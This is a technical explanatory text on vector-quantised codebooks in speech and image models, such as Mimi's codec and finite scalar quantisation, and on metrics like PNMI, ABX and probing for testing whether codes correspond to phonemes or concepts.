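*Moshi* (2024), which presents a spoken-dialogue system, describes a speech codec called Mimi. Its encoder takes in 24,000 samples a second and shortens the sequence in five steps, by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2. The combined factor of 1,920 leaves 12.5 frames a second, or one every 80 milliseconds. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) describes these frames as fixed 80-millisecond segments of speech.

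Mimi's codes are spaced 80 milliseconds apart, but a code can depend on much more audio than that. Mimi's encoder includes a transformer, a network that combines information from many positions, and it can use 250 frames of earlier context. The *Moshi* paper gives the length of this context as 20 seconds in one place and 10 in another. The same sound can therefore receive different codes after different sentences. A fixed window can also include the end of one phoneme and the start of the next, which complicates any comparison between codes and phonemes.

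Image grids differ just as widely. For images of 256 × 256 pixels, Reyhanian and Wiskott used a 64 × 64 grid, with one position per 4 × 4 pixel patch, while the rate-distortion study used a 16 × 16 grid, with one position per 16 × 16 pixel patch. A 4 × 4 patch will seldom contain a whole object, so a model with such a fine grid has to represent an object as a pattern of codes. Here too, the encoder's layers mix in information from beyond the patch.

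### Codebooks in sequence

Residual quantisation uses several codebooks in turn. The first codes the encoder's output, the second codes the error the first left, and so on. The decoder receives the sum of the chosen vectors. If r₁ is the encoder's output and qₖ is the vector chosen at stage k, the next stage codes rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ.

In the four-code example from the earlier sections, the output (0.8, 0.3) selected code 2, at (1, 0), and left the residual (−0.2, 0.3). Suppose a second codebook holds (0.25, 0.25), (−0.25, 0.25), (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25). Its second entry is nearest to the residual, so the decoder receives (1, 0) + (−0.25, 0.25) = (0.75, 0.25). The squared error drops from 0.13 to 0.005. The two codebooks together store eight vectors, which can form 16 different sums.

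The first index can be read alone as a rough description of the output, but the second can only be interpreted together with the first. After code 3, at (0, 1), the same second-stage code produces (−0.25, 1.25). It only lowers the first number by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25. A researcher who gathers every input with that second index will get pieces of four separate cells that share only the direction of the error left by the first code. The correction might still have the same audible or visible effect everywhere, but the method doesn't ensure this.

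Mimi has eight codebooks of 2,048 codes each. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each index takes 11 bits, and the eight indices for a frame take 88. At 12.5 frames a second, that is 1,100 bits a second. The first codebook contributes 137.5 of these, so a study of that codebook alone covers an eighth of the nominal bits. The 16,384 stored vectors can form 2⁸⁸ combinations in a frame, about 3 × 10²⁶, which is far too many to catalogue.

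What a codebook describes also depends on how the designers connected it to the others. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) examines Mimi and the codec of S2, a speech synthesiser. In S2's codec, the second codebook corrects the first by describing what it left unexplained. In Mimi, the second codebook gives a coarse acoustic description of the whole frame, in parallel with the first, and only the third and later codebooks describe errors.

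### Codebooks side by side

Product quantisation cuts a vector into parts and gives each part its own codebook. The four-code example has this form, because its codes (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are all the pairs that 0 and 1 can make. The storage saving grows with the size of the codebooks. Two codebooks of 256 codes each store 512 vectors in total and offer 256² = 65,536 combinations.

Each index fully specifies its own part of the vector, whatever the other indices are. One index could therefore correspond to an object's colour and another to its shape if the encoder put colour and shape in different parts. Nothing in the method encourages this separation, although some designs give every dimension its own codebook in the hope of achieving it. If the encoder spreads colour over both parts, neither index alone identifies the colour.

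Hierarchical quantisation uses grids of different spacing. Reyhanian and Wiskott's two-level model follows VQ-VAE-2, a 2019 extension of the VQ-VAE, and has a bottom grid of 64 × 64 codes and a top grid of 32 × 32. Each top code covers the area of four bottom codes, and the decoder receives both levels together. The top level gets its input from the bottom level's representation before quantisation, so it has no independent source of information about the picture. People nonetheless commonly interpret the top codes as layout and the bottom codes as texture.

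From this, Reyhanian and Wiskott predicted that a single-level model of equal capacity would reconstruct pictures just as well. They trained both kinds on ImageNet, took the same precautions against unused codes, and judged the results comparable. Yet the two-level model was ahead by 0.3 to 0.5 decibels in every configuration they list. A likely reason is their definition of capacity, which multiplies the number of codes by the number of dimensions and does not count bits. Their largest single-level model used 64 × 64 × 13 = 53,248 bits per picture. Its two-level counterpart, with 4,096 codes per level, used (64 × 64 + 32 × 32) × 12 = 61,440, or 15 per cent more. Pairing their 8-dimensional models by bits removes the lead:

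| Single level: codes | Bits | PSNR (decibels) | Two levels: codes per level | Bits | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 45,056 | 34.5 | 512 | 46,080 | 34.5 |
| 4,096 | 49,152 | 35.0 | 1,024 | 51,200 | 34.9 |
| 8,192 | 53,248 | 35.3 | 2,048 | 56,320 | 35.4 |

Their conclusion is therefore better supported by this count than by their own. They also tried conditioning the bottom level on the top one, which made no measurable difference to accuracy. Earlier work, however, had found that this conditioning can shift information from the bottom level to the top, so two models may reconstruct an image equally well while their top codes carry different amounts of information about it.

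### Fixed grids

Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, use fixed codes instead of learned ones. In finite scalar quantisation (FSQ), the encoder outputs only a few numbers, typically fewer than ten, and the quantiser squeezes each into a fixed range and rounds it to one of L levels. For L = 3, it rounds tanh(z), where z is the encoder's number and tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The output (0.8, 0.3, −1.5) becomes (0.66, 0.29, −0.91) after tanh and (1, 0, −1) after rounding. Three numbers with three levels each give 3³ = 27 codes. For a codebook of about 1,000, the researchers recommend four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels, which give 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 codes.

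Lookup-free quantisation (LFQ) keeps only the sign of each number. Sixteen numbers then give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 codes, which lie at the corners of a 16-dimensional cube.

An FSQ index encodes a position on several ordered scales, and an LFQ index encodes a series of yes-or-no values. Code 23 in the example is (1, 0, 0), one step from code 22 along the last scale. It is therefore more natural to interpret individual coordinates than the whole index. The ordered levels of an FSQ coordinate are better suited to representing a property such as loudness than a set of unrelated categories.

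FSQ fixes the codes in advance, but training still determines what each one means. As Mentzer and colleagues explain, the encoder and decoder can absorb the complexity that a learned codebook would otherwise supply. Each grid cell is a simple box, but the set of pictures assigned to it can have a very complicated boundary. Two FSQ models with the same levels have identical codes, yet (1, 0, −1) might correspond to sky in one and fur in the other. *Finite Scalar Quantization Enables Redundant and Transmission-Robust Neural Audio Compression* (2025) points out that two encoders could share a decoder without retraining if they learned to divide the grid's space in similar ways. The common grid makes this possible but does not ensure it.

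### A comparison at equal rate

In 2023, FSQ's fixed grid seemed to reduce quality very little. Mentzer and colleagues compared FSQ with vector quantisation on small ImageNet pictures. Beyond about 1,000 codes, FSQ produced better samples, because vector quantisation deteriorated as its codebook grew. The rate-distortion study returned to the comparison in 2026 with better-trained codebooks. It attached each quantiser to the same pretrained image encoder and allowed 512 codes per picture, each chosen from 65,536 possibilities, for a total of 8,192 bits. The last column gives the reconstruction FID after the decoder was trained further.

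| Quantiser | Distortion | Codes in use | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, with distribution matching | 0.201 | 99.9% | 0.86 |
| Product, with moving averages | 0.209 | 100% | 0.93 |
| Binary spherical (signs, after scaling to equal length) | 0.231 | 100% | 1.07 |
| FSQ | 0.272 | 100% | 1.23 |
| LFQ | 0.279 | 29.8% | 1.30 |
| Vector, with the standard loss | 0.422 | 0.2% | 5.05 |

The best possible vector codebook has an error no higher than that of any grid or product with the same number of codes, since it could contain the same vectors. Its advantage is largest when dimensions vary together. For example, if points are spread evenly along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), vector quantisation with four codes can place all of them on the diagonal. A product with two levels per number, 0.25 and 0.75, places two of its four codes at (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25), where there are no data,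 and its average squared error is four times as large. The last row of the table shows that this advantage disappears when training fails to find a good codebook.

In practice, the vector quantiser beat product quantisation by only 4 per cent. It also split each 32-number vector into two halves and coded them separately, so even with this method no single index described a whole position in the picture. The researchers note that squared error does not capture semantic differences, so lower distortion is not evidence that the codes are easier to interpret.

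### The training objective

Codebooks of the same size and spacing can draw different distinctions, because training determines which inputs end up close together. The Mimi researchers deliberately shaped their first codebook using WavLM, a network trained on unlabelled speech. WavLM's activation vectors carry a good deal of linguistic content. The researchers averaged these vectors down to 12.5 a second and added a loss term that pushes the codebook's output, after a linear map, to point in the same direction as the averaged vector. Because WavLM uses sound from before and after each moment, the target for a code reflects some speech that Mimi has not yet received.

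The extra term made the first codebook much better at telling phonemes apart, but it made the audio worse. The researchers suspected that the residual chain was the cause, because the first codebook had to capture phonetic content at the expense of sound quality and the later ones could encode only what it left over. They therefore moved the first codebook out of the chain, which gave a better balance between phonetic content and sound quality. Mimi's first codebook emphasises linguistic content because its designers trained it to, and a codec trained only on reconstruction need not do the same.

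### Codes placed where the signal changes

Dieleman and colleagues built an autoencoder that records changes, so that it uses fewer codes on silence than on speech. Its encoder produces four channels of 500 values a second, which the quantiser rounds to 15 levels. A penalty on the difference between successive values makes each channel tend to stay constant for a while and then jump. Run-length encoding stores each constant stretch as a value and a length, so that 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 becomes (5, 4), (2, 2). The quantiser keeps the old level until the value has moved by more than a full step, which stops values near the border between two levels from flipping back and forth.

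Events in this system are dense where the speech changes, such as from one phoneme to the next, and sparse in silence. A single event gives the level of one channel and how long it lasts, and the other three channels may hold the rest of the description. The researchers still had to choose the average rate, and they aimed for 75 events a second. During training, the program raises the penalty when there are more events than that and lowers it when there are fewer. A speech recogniser recovered phonemes more accurately at higher rates, but lower rates give shorter sequences, which are easier for a generative model to learn.

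A codebook with evenly spaced codes can also yield units of varying length. Duration-penalised dynamic programming, which *Word Segmentation on Discovered Phone Units with Dynamic Programming and Self-Supervised Scoring* (2022) introduced under that name, rewards neighbouring frames for sharing a code. Visser and Kamper (2025), in *Spoken Language Modeling with Duration-Penalized Self-Supervised Units*, write the method as a search for the sequence of codes u₁, …, u_T that minimises

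Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − c(uₜ)‖² − λ·[uₜ = uₜ₋₁] )

where xₜ is the activation vector of frame t, c(uₜ) is the vector of its code, and the bracket equals 1 if the code repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise. With codes at 0 and 1 and frames at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, nearest-neighbour lookup picks the codes 0, 1, 0 at a cost of 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.21. Using code 0 throughout costs 0.41, minus 2λ for two repeats. Once λ exceeds 0.1, the three frames merge into one unit.

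Raising λ can change what a code covers without changing the codebook. In one recording, Visser and Kamper found a code for the vowel of "bit" followed by a code for "s". At a high λ, a third code replaced both and covered the two sounds. At lower settings, that code had appeared only at the boundary between them.

The best granularity depends on the task, even for the same speech and the same number of bits. Visser and Kamper ran k-means on WavLM's activations with 100 to 1,000 codes and trained a language model on each version of the units. At about 190 bits a second, 100 codes with no reward for longer units did best at telling isolated speech sounds apart, but 500 codes with longer units led to far fewer word errors in regenerated whole sentences. Longer units also helped the language models distinguish real words from invented ones at every codebook size except 100. The researchers suggest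 that longer units depend on their context, so they work only if there are enough codes for the variety of contexts.

### Settings and data

Several facts about a codebook would be the same whatever it was trained on. Mimi would produce a frame every 80 milliseconds even from recordings of rain, and an autoencoder with a target of 75 events a second would adjust its penalty to approach that rate for music. Similarly, we can't infer how many kinds of sound or texture exist from the 2,048 codes in a codebook or the 512 codes in a picture.

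The data do influence where the codes go. The timing of events reflects the recording, even though their average rate does not. How the error falls as K grows also reflects the structure of the data. For the eight recordings, the error drops from 207.5 to 2 by K = 4 and can then fall by at most 2 more, because the measurements form four tight pairs. The ImageNet vectors in the rate-distortion study show no such bend between 1,024 and 65,536 codes. Each doubling in that range cut the distortion by 6.5 to 8.1 per cent, close to the steady 8.3 per cent that K^(−2/d) gives for 16 dimensions. The curve gives no sign of a natural number of codes in that range, but there could be one below 1,024, and groups of many different sizes would also produce a smooth curve.

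A boundary that persists across codebook sizes is better evidence of structure than one that appears at a single size. In the example, every codebook with K ≥ 2 separates the vowel from the consonants, but only those with K ≥ 4 separate the two consonants from each other. A researcher who trained only the three-code version would conclude that the data contain two vowels and one consonant.

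## How can one test whether a code means something?

A boundary that persists across codebook sizes could still separate things that nobody has a name for. To test what a code means, researchers compare the inputs assigned to it with labels from outside the network, or they change the code and observe the output. Reading a sample of a code's inputs is the weakest test. Counting how often each code occurs with each label is stronger because it covers every input, including those that don't fit the apparent pattern. Both tests show only that a code and a label occur together, but changing the code can show that the network uses it.

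### Reading the inputs that select a code

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) fits a codebook to the activation vectors of trained language models. With a Qwen model, the method found about 400 concepts for each of three classification tasks. The researchers made word clouds from the 100 words that most often selected a code, and the main text shows six of these clouds, from news stories. One is full of baseball players' names and another of cancer treatment terms. The clouds suggest what a code might mean, but six clear examples are little evidence about the other 390 or so. They also don't show whether the baseball code covers most baseball names or shares them with other codes.

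The same researchers had three language models rank the concepts from their method and two other methods by how well they fitted the classifier's output. They left out inputs on which no two models agreed. The ranking is less subjective than one person's reading, but it only shows which of the three explanations fits best, and that one may still fit poorly. Leaving out those inputs also removes the hardest cases.

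Charting the whole codebook avoids having to pick examples. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier, 2025) plots phonemes against codes and shades each cell by how much of the code's time falls on that phoneme. The dark cells form a diagonal. Code numbers are arbitrary, so a diagonal can appear only if someone sorts the codes by phoneme. Sorting random codes would also produce a diagonal, though a fainter one, so the darkness of the cells is better evidence than the diagonal that codes correspond to phonemes.

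### Counting codes against labels

The numerical measures start from the same kind of table, which shows how often each label and code occur together. For speech, forced-alignment software uses a transcript to mark where each phoneme starts and ends in the recording. Each short frame of audio then has a phoneme i and a code j, and p(i, j) is the share of frames with that combination. *HuBERT* (2021), which presents a speech network trained to predict k-means codes, uses these shares to define phone purity, cluster purity and PNMI (phone-normalised mutual information).

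| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Phone purity | Σⱼ maxᵢ p(i, j) | Accuracy of guessing each code's most common phoneme |
| Cluster purity | Σᵢ maxⱼ p(i, j) | Share of frames that have their phoneme's most common code |
| H(phoneme \| code) | −Σᵢⱼ p(i, j) log₂ p(i \| j) | Uncertainty about the phoneme once the code is known |
| H(code \| phoneme) | −Σᵢⱼ p(i, j) log₂ p(j \| i) | Uncertainty about the code once the phoneme is known |
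| PNMI | 1 − H(phoneme \| code) / H(phoneme) | Share of the uncertainty about the phoneme that the code removes |

Phone purity is the average purity of the codes, weighted by how often each code occurs. H(phoneme | code) and H(code | phoneme) measure different things. Suppose codes A and B occur only on /s/, codes C and D occur only on /t/, and all four are equally common. The two phonemes are then equally likely, so H(phoneme) is 1 bit. Each code identifies the phoneme, so H(phoneme | code) is 0 bits and PNMI is 1 − 0/1 = 1. PNMI reaches this maximum even though each phoneme is split between two codes. Because of that split, knowing the phoneme still leaves two equally likely codes, so H(code | phoneme) is 1 bit.

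Suppose codes A and B both appear only when the same phoneme is spoken. This supports the claim that each code stands for one phoneme, but not that a phoneme has only one code. The two codes might differ in the speaker's voice or the next vowel, or there might be no audible difference between them.

*Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues, 2021) used a normalised mutual information (NMI) that also penalises surplus codes. This NMI is 2I / (H(phoneme) + H(code)), where I = H(phoneme) − H(phoneme | code). The next table gives these measures for eight frames, four of /s/ and four of /t/. Its last column gives the average PNMI if the same codes were assigned to the frames at random.

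| Codebook | Phone purity | Cluster purity | H(code \| phoneme) | PNMI | NMI | PNMI by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code for everything | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two codes, each 75% one phoneme | 75% | 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| One code per phoneme | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Two codes per phoneme (A to D) | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| One code per frame | 100% | 25% | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

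A purity of 75 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because using a single code for everything scores 50 per cent. The corresponding PNMI is only 0.19. Purity reaches 100 per cent when every frame has its own code, even though such codes only number the frames. *HuBERT* therefore advises against comparing purity between codebooks of different sizes. PNMI has the same weakness, because splitting a code in two can never lower it.

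*HuBERT* reports results for k-means run on simple measurements of the sound spectrum. Going from 100 codes to 500 raised phone purity from 33.5 to 35.6 per cent and PNMI from 0.255 to 0.287, but cluster purity fell from 9.9 to 3.1 per cent because each phoneme's frames spread over more codes.

### Chance baselines and selection effects

To get the chance scores in the last column of the table, a researcher shuffles the codes among the frames and recalculates the score. In the row for codes A to D, each code gets two random frames. These have different phonemes four times in seven, which leaves 0.57 bits of uncertainty on average and gives a PNMI of 0.43. With 8,000 frames instead of eight, the chance score would be close to zero. When every frame has its own code, shuffling always gives a PNMI of 1, so the perfect score in that row is no better than chance.

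Shuffling keeps each code as common as it was in the real data, which matters when the network uses its codebook unevenly. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* uses a codebook of 2,048 codes and reports shuffled PNMI scores of 0.22 for 2,436 frames of one sentence and 0.29 for 1,925 frames of another. If the researchers had instead drawn codes uniformly at random from the whole codebook, most of those codes would have had only one or two frames. The chance score would then have been much higher, and the real codes would have looked worse than they were.

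A shuffled baseline is easy to beat because it removes every connection between the codes and the sound. Higy and colleagues also scored untrained networks with random weights. Their codes still depend on the input, so the comparison shows how much of the match is due to training.

The Mimi researchers also used random reassignment to test the narrower hypothesis that a phoneme gets the same codes in both sentences. For each phoneme, they pooled its frames from the two sentences, divided them at random into two groups 1,000 times, and measured how much the groups' code frequencies differed each time. The difference between the actual sentences was significantly larger than these random differences for 14 of 15 phonemes, so the codes depended on more than the phoneme.

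Choosing which codes to report can distort the result too. Suppose 20 codes in a codebook of 100 have a purity of 95 per cent, the other 80 have 40 per cent, and all are equally common. The average is 51 per cent, but a researcher who scores only the readable codes will report 95 per cent. Rare codes make this worse, because a code that occurs once always has a purity of 100 per cent. Choosing codes on one set of recordings and scoring them on another stops chance from inflating their purity, but the result still applies only to the chosen codes.

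Selecting inputs has a similar effect. The Mimi study kept only recordings with the most common number of frames, which left 58 of 630 speakers for one sentence and 55 for the other. The researchers found no clustering of excluded speakers by dialect or gender, but the selection removed most variation in overall speaking rate, which could affect the codes.

### ABX discrimination and probing classifiers

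ABX discrimination measures whether a representation puts two recordings of the same sound closer together than recordings of different sounds. Each trial uses three recordings. Recordings a and x might both contain "beg", while b contains "bag". With d as the distance between two recordings, the error for one trial is:

- 1 if d(a, x) > d(b, x)
- ½ if d(a, x) = d(b, x)
- 0 if d(a, x) < d(b, x)

The score is the average over many trials, and guessing gives 50 per cent. For sequences of codes, Higy and colleagues used edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence.

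Edit distance treats any two different codes as equally far apart. In the four-code example, suppose each recording is one frame long, with a and x containing /s/ and b containing /t/. Recording b never shares a code with x. Half the time, a and x have the same code and the error is 0. Otherwise, one has code A and the other has code B, so x is equally far from a and b, and the error is ½. The average error is therefore 25 per cent, even though PNMI is 1. With k equally common codes per phoneme, the error is ½(1 − 1/k), which approaches the ½ expected from guessing as k grows. Using the distance between the codes' vectors instead would reduce this error if the vectors for A and B were close together.

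ABX also needs recordings that line up with the sounds being tested. In the Mimi study, phonemes lasted 82 milliseconds on average in one sentence and 74 in the other, with wide variation, so Mimi's 80-millisecond codes often cover parts of several phonemes. The researchers therefore preferred counts. Counting only reduces the problem, because they labelled each code with the phoneme that filled most of its 80 milliseconds and ignored the rest.

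A probing classifier is a small model trained to predict a label from a representation. For single codes, it adds little to the count table. Higy and colleagues prove that a classifier outputting the observed phoneme frequencies for each code has an average loss equal to H(phoneme | code). Its accuracy on the same data is the phone purity. But researchers can test a probe on new recordings, where a codebook with one code per training frame would do no better than guessing. Probes can also take many codes at once. For example, Higy and colleagues trained one to identify the speaker from how often each code occurred in a recording.

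### A comparison of four metrics

Higy and colleagues compared NMI, ABX, probing classifiers and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA takes many pairs of recordings, measures the distance between their code sequences and the distance between their phoneme transcripts, and correlates the two sets of distances.

The researchers trained a VQ-VAE to reconstruct about 15 hours of speech. They also trained a second kind of network to match spoken captions to photographs, with a codebook after the first, second or third of its recurrent layers, which carry information along the recording. They trained each version three times at each of six codebook sizes, from 32 to 1,024, and tested all 72 networks on spoken captions.

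NMI and the probes gave similar results, as the proof predicts. In the caption network, both gave higher scores for the first two positions and for larger codebooks. The RSA scores differed in three ways. They were about as high for the third position as for the second, they were highest for medium-sized codebooks at the first position, and they were very low for untrained networks.

The researchers attribute this to RSA's sensitivity to unrelated information. If a code depends on both the phoneme and the speaker, a probe can still recover the phoneme, but two people saying the same words will produce different code sequences, which lowers the RSA score. Their speaker probe supports this explanation, since codes at the first position identified speakers best, especially with large codebooks. They did not test the explanation on artificial codes with known contents, which would have been more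 conclusive.

ABX differed most from the other measures, and its correlation with RSA across the caption networks was only 0.16. The researchers had calculated RSA on whole captions but ABX on clips of three phonemes. When they recalculated RSA on the same clips, the correlation rose to 0.93. They then ran the networks on whole captions and cut the clips out of the resulting codes. ABX's correlation with whole-caption RSA was still only 0.14, so the low correlation was due to the short sequences and not to the networks' unfamiliarity with short recordings. With a large codebook, two short sequences often have no code in common, so nearly all the distances are at or near the maximum.

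The VQ-VAE did not show this discrepancy, with correlations of 0.93 for whole captions and 0.92 for clips. Its codes depend on a short stretch of sound, while the caption network's codes can depend on the whole caption. Higy and colleagues recommend using several metrics, and using NMI or probes for short clips. They judged the overall match between codes and phonemes to be moderate at best.

### Changing a code and observing the output

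All these measures are correlational. A code could match /s/ perfectly even if the decoder does not use it and produces the sound from other codes. A researcher can test whether the decoder uses the code by replacing it and decoding the result.

The Mimi researchers tested this by changing codes in eight sentences from one speaker and measuring a speech recogniser's word error rate. The rate was 19 per cent on the original audio and 49 per cent after Mimi had encoded and decoded it with the codes unchanged, so 49 per cent is the right baseline. Replacing one code from the first codebook left the rate at 49 per cent. Replacing every code from that codebook with the same one raised it to 70 per cent.

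This shows that the decoder uses the first codebook, but not what any single code means, because almost any damage on that scale would cause errors. A more specific test would replace the codes for /s/ with codes for /t/ throughout a recording and check whether listeners hear "tip" instead of "sip". The control would substitute other codes equally far from the originals. Researchers have run such swaps in language models with codebooks. For world models, they have used Grad-CAM, which leaves the codes unchanged and estimates which parts of an image influenced a result.

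When a codebook is added to a trained network, the network does not use the codes, so researchers have to change the activation vector rather than the code. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* averages the activations assigned to a code to get a vector v, then removes that direction from an activation h, which becomes h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v. It then measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction changes. The paper's method caused the largest change in six of nine comparisons with two clustering methods.

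In some cases, however, the test barely separates the methods. For the RoBERTa model on news stories, the changes were 0.726 for the codebook, 0.722 for hierarchical clustering and 0.718 for k-means. The three methods may have found the same concepts. Or, because an average activation includes whatever all the model's activations have in common, removing it could disturb the model regardless of the concept. Removing the average of a random group of words would help distinguish these explanations.

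### Stability across training runs

If a code reflects something in the data, a similar code should appear when the model is retrained with a different random seed. The numbering of codes is arbitrary in each run, so a researcher has to match the two codebooks before comparing them. One way is to run both networks on the same inputs and count how often code j in the first run coincides with code k in the second. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the most agreement.

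If both codebooks describe the same frozen network, as with k-means, one can instead match codes by the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. This is unreliable for a VQ-VAE trained from scratch, because each run has its own encoder and the same direction can mean different things in different runs.

Two training runs can have the same PNMI but different codes. Suppose one run splits /s/ between two codes by the speaker's voice, and another splits it by the next vowel. Both can have a PNMI of 1. But if voice and vowel are independent and evenly split, the best one-to-one matching between the two runs' codes agrees on only half the /s/ frames.

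Most of the evidence on codebooks concerns scores. *HuBERT* repeated k-means ten times in each of several settings, and the standard deviation of PNMI never exceeded 0.012. This shows that the amount of phonetic information is stable, but not that the codes are. Similarly, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* ran its method from three random starting points, and the effect of removing a concept from RoBERTa on news stories varied by only about 0.003, but the three runs could still have divided the words into different concepts.

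Researchers have matched individual units mainly in other kinds of model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two runs on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features, though smaller models tended to share more. The result depends on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) matches features whose cosine similarity is above 0.7, and also uses a stricter criterion under which the vectors that detect features and those that write them back must give the same pairing. Forcing the pairs to be one-to-one may matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a 98 per cent overlap between the features matched by nearest neighbour and those matched in one-to-one pairs.

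Similar vectors may still affect the network differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting the share of matched pairs that have the same effect on the output. In DINOv2, a vision network, that share rose between layers 6 and 11.

Discrete units can be much more reproducible than these features. *Targeted Time‐Varying Functional Connectivity* used hidden Markov models, which assign each moment of a recording to one of a few states. The researchers trained each model five times, kept the best run, and repeated this procedure 100 times. After matching the states between repetitions, they found an average similarity of 0.96 for the standard model and 0.99 for their own. Keeping the best of five runs makes the results more alike, so single runs may vary more.

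Stability within one trained network is a separate question, and testing it requires changing the input or its context. *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens* (2024) shows that audio codecs can give the same stretch of sound different codes when it is cut out of a longer recording or slightly altered. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) reports a perfect stability score of 1.000, but as the researchers acknowledge, this result was certain in advance because the network had no randomness and would always give the same video the same codes.

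### What a convincing claim must show

A convincing claim that a particular code stands for a particular thing needs evidence of the following:

- The label fits nearly all the inputs that select the code, including new inputs that played no part in choosing the label.
- The researchers report how much of the category the code covers and which other codes share it.
- The match is better than both a shuffled baseline with the same usage frequencies and an untrained network.
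- Any average covers all the codes in use, or a random sample of them.
- Changing the code changes the output as the label predicts, and a control substitution does not.
- Retraining produces a matching code.

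## Do speech codes correspond to phonemes?

Phonemes are the obvious candidates for what speech codes represent, because linguists have already listed them and many recordings come with transcripts. A phoneme distinguishes one word from another, but it can cover several different sounds. Most Americans pronounce the English phoneme /t/ with a puff of air in "top", without one in "stop", and as a quick tap of the tongue in "water". Replacing one of these variants, called allophones, with another sounds odd but doesn't produce a different word. A code might match a phoneme, an allophone, or a stretch of sound that has no common name, such as the end of a vowel and the start of the next consonant.

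Forced-alignment software, which matches a transcript to a recording, takes its phoneme labels from a pronouncing dictionary. A typical dictionary lists the same /t/ for "top", "stop" and "water", so researchers can use these labels to show that several codes share a phoneme, but not that each of those codes stands for an allophone.

### Early results

Van den Oord and colleagues made the first well-known comparison of speech codes with phonemes in 2017. They trained a VQ-VAE on speech without transcripts, using a codebook of 128 entries and one code every 40 milliseconds, and then assigned each code to whichever of 41 phonemes it most often coincided with. These assignments were right 49.3 per cent of the time. Codes unrelated to the sound would have scored 7.2 per cent, the share of the most common phoneme. The codes clearly carried phonetic information, but slightly more than half of the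 time a code coincided with a phoneme other than the one assigned to it. The researchers note that using the preceding codes as well would make the mapping more accurate.

A much larger codebook does somewhat better. *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019) reports 64.5 per cent accuracy with 32,768 codes, compared with 128 codes in 2017. The two results are not directly comparable, because always guessing silence scored 16 per cent in the 2019 test. The researchers assigned codes to phonemes on one set of recordings and measured accuracy on another, so a large codebook could not score well just by giving each frame its own code.

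In the 2017 paper's voice exchange, the words stayed the same when the decoder received another speaker's label. The reconstruction changed the intonation even with the original speaker's label. However, the paper's other speech networks produced five to ten times as many codes per second as the network in the phoneme comparison. The voice exchange therefore appears to have used a different codebook, so it provides little evidence about the 128 codes in the phoneme comparison.

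In *Unsupervised acoustic unit discovery for speech synthesis using discrete latent-variable neural networks*, Eloff, Nortje and colleagues (2019) trained VQ-VAEs on about 15 hours of English from 100 speakers. They measured the ABX error, the rate at which a representation fails to match two recordings of the same sound. Giving the decoder the speaker's identity lowered the error for the decoder's output from 26.0 to 22.1 per cent. The codes themselves distinguished phonemes less well than the spectral measurements that the network took as input, with an error of 28.6 per cent compared with 22.7 per cent, though they needed only about a ninth as many bits.

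Later systems achieved a closer match by training for it. In *SpeechTokenizer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained the first codebook of a codec to match the activation vectors of the speech network HuBERT. They compared the codes with phonemes on the training part of TIMIT, a set of phonetically transcribed American English sentences. SpeechTokenizer's first codebook had a PNMI of 0.71, so knowing the code removes 71 per cent of the uncertainty about the phoneme. EnCodec, a codec trained only to reconstruct audio, scored 0.28 and left more than 600 codes in its first codebook unused.

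Zhang and colleagues also decoded speech from the first codebook alone. A speech recogniser then got 9.6 per cent of words wrong, against 5.0 per cent with all eight codebooks. Similarity to the original voice fell from 0.97 to 0.74. The first codebook therefore conveyed most words, but much of the information about the speaker's voice was in the others.

### The codes of Mimi

*Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* extends this analysis to Mimi, whose first codebook imitates the speech network WavLM. The researchers used the two sentences that all 630 TIMIT speakers read, SA1 ("She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year") and SA2 ("Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that"). They labelled each 80-millisecond frame with the phoneme that fills most of it.

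| | SA1 | SA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 58 | 55 |
| Frames per recording | 42 | 35 |
| Average uncertainty about the phoneme, given the code | 0.31 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Average uncertainty about the code, given the phoneme | 2.58 bits | 2.63 bits |
| PNMI | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A typical code occurred with its most common phoneme about 89 per cent of the time, but a typical phoneme occurred with its most common code only 39 per cent of the time. Six equally common codes would give an uncertainty of 2.58 bits, since 2^2.58 ≈ 6. The researchers conclude that codes in the first codebook represent variants that depend on the surrounding sounds, rather than phonemes themselves.

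The figure of 0.31 bits probably makes the codes look purer than they are. A PNMI of 0.84 means that 16 per cent of the uncertainty about the phoneme remains once the code is known. If that 16 per cent were 0.31 bits, the total would be 0.31 / 0.16 ≈ 1.9 bits, which would fit about four equally common phonemes, but the recordings contain about 25. The 0.31 bits is therefore probably an unweighted average over codes, which counts a code that occurs once as much as one that occurs a hundred times. Weighted by frequency, the average would be roughly 0.7 bits.

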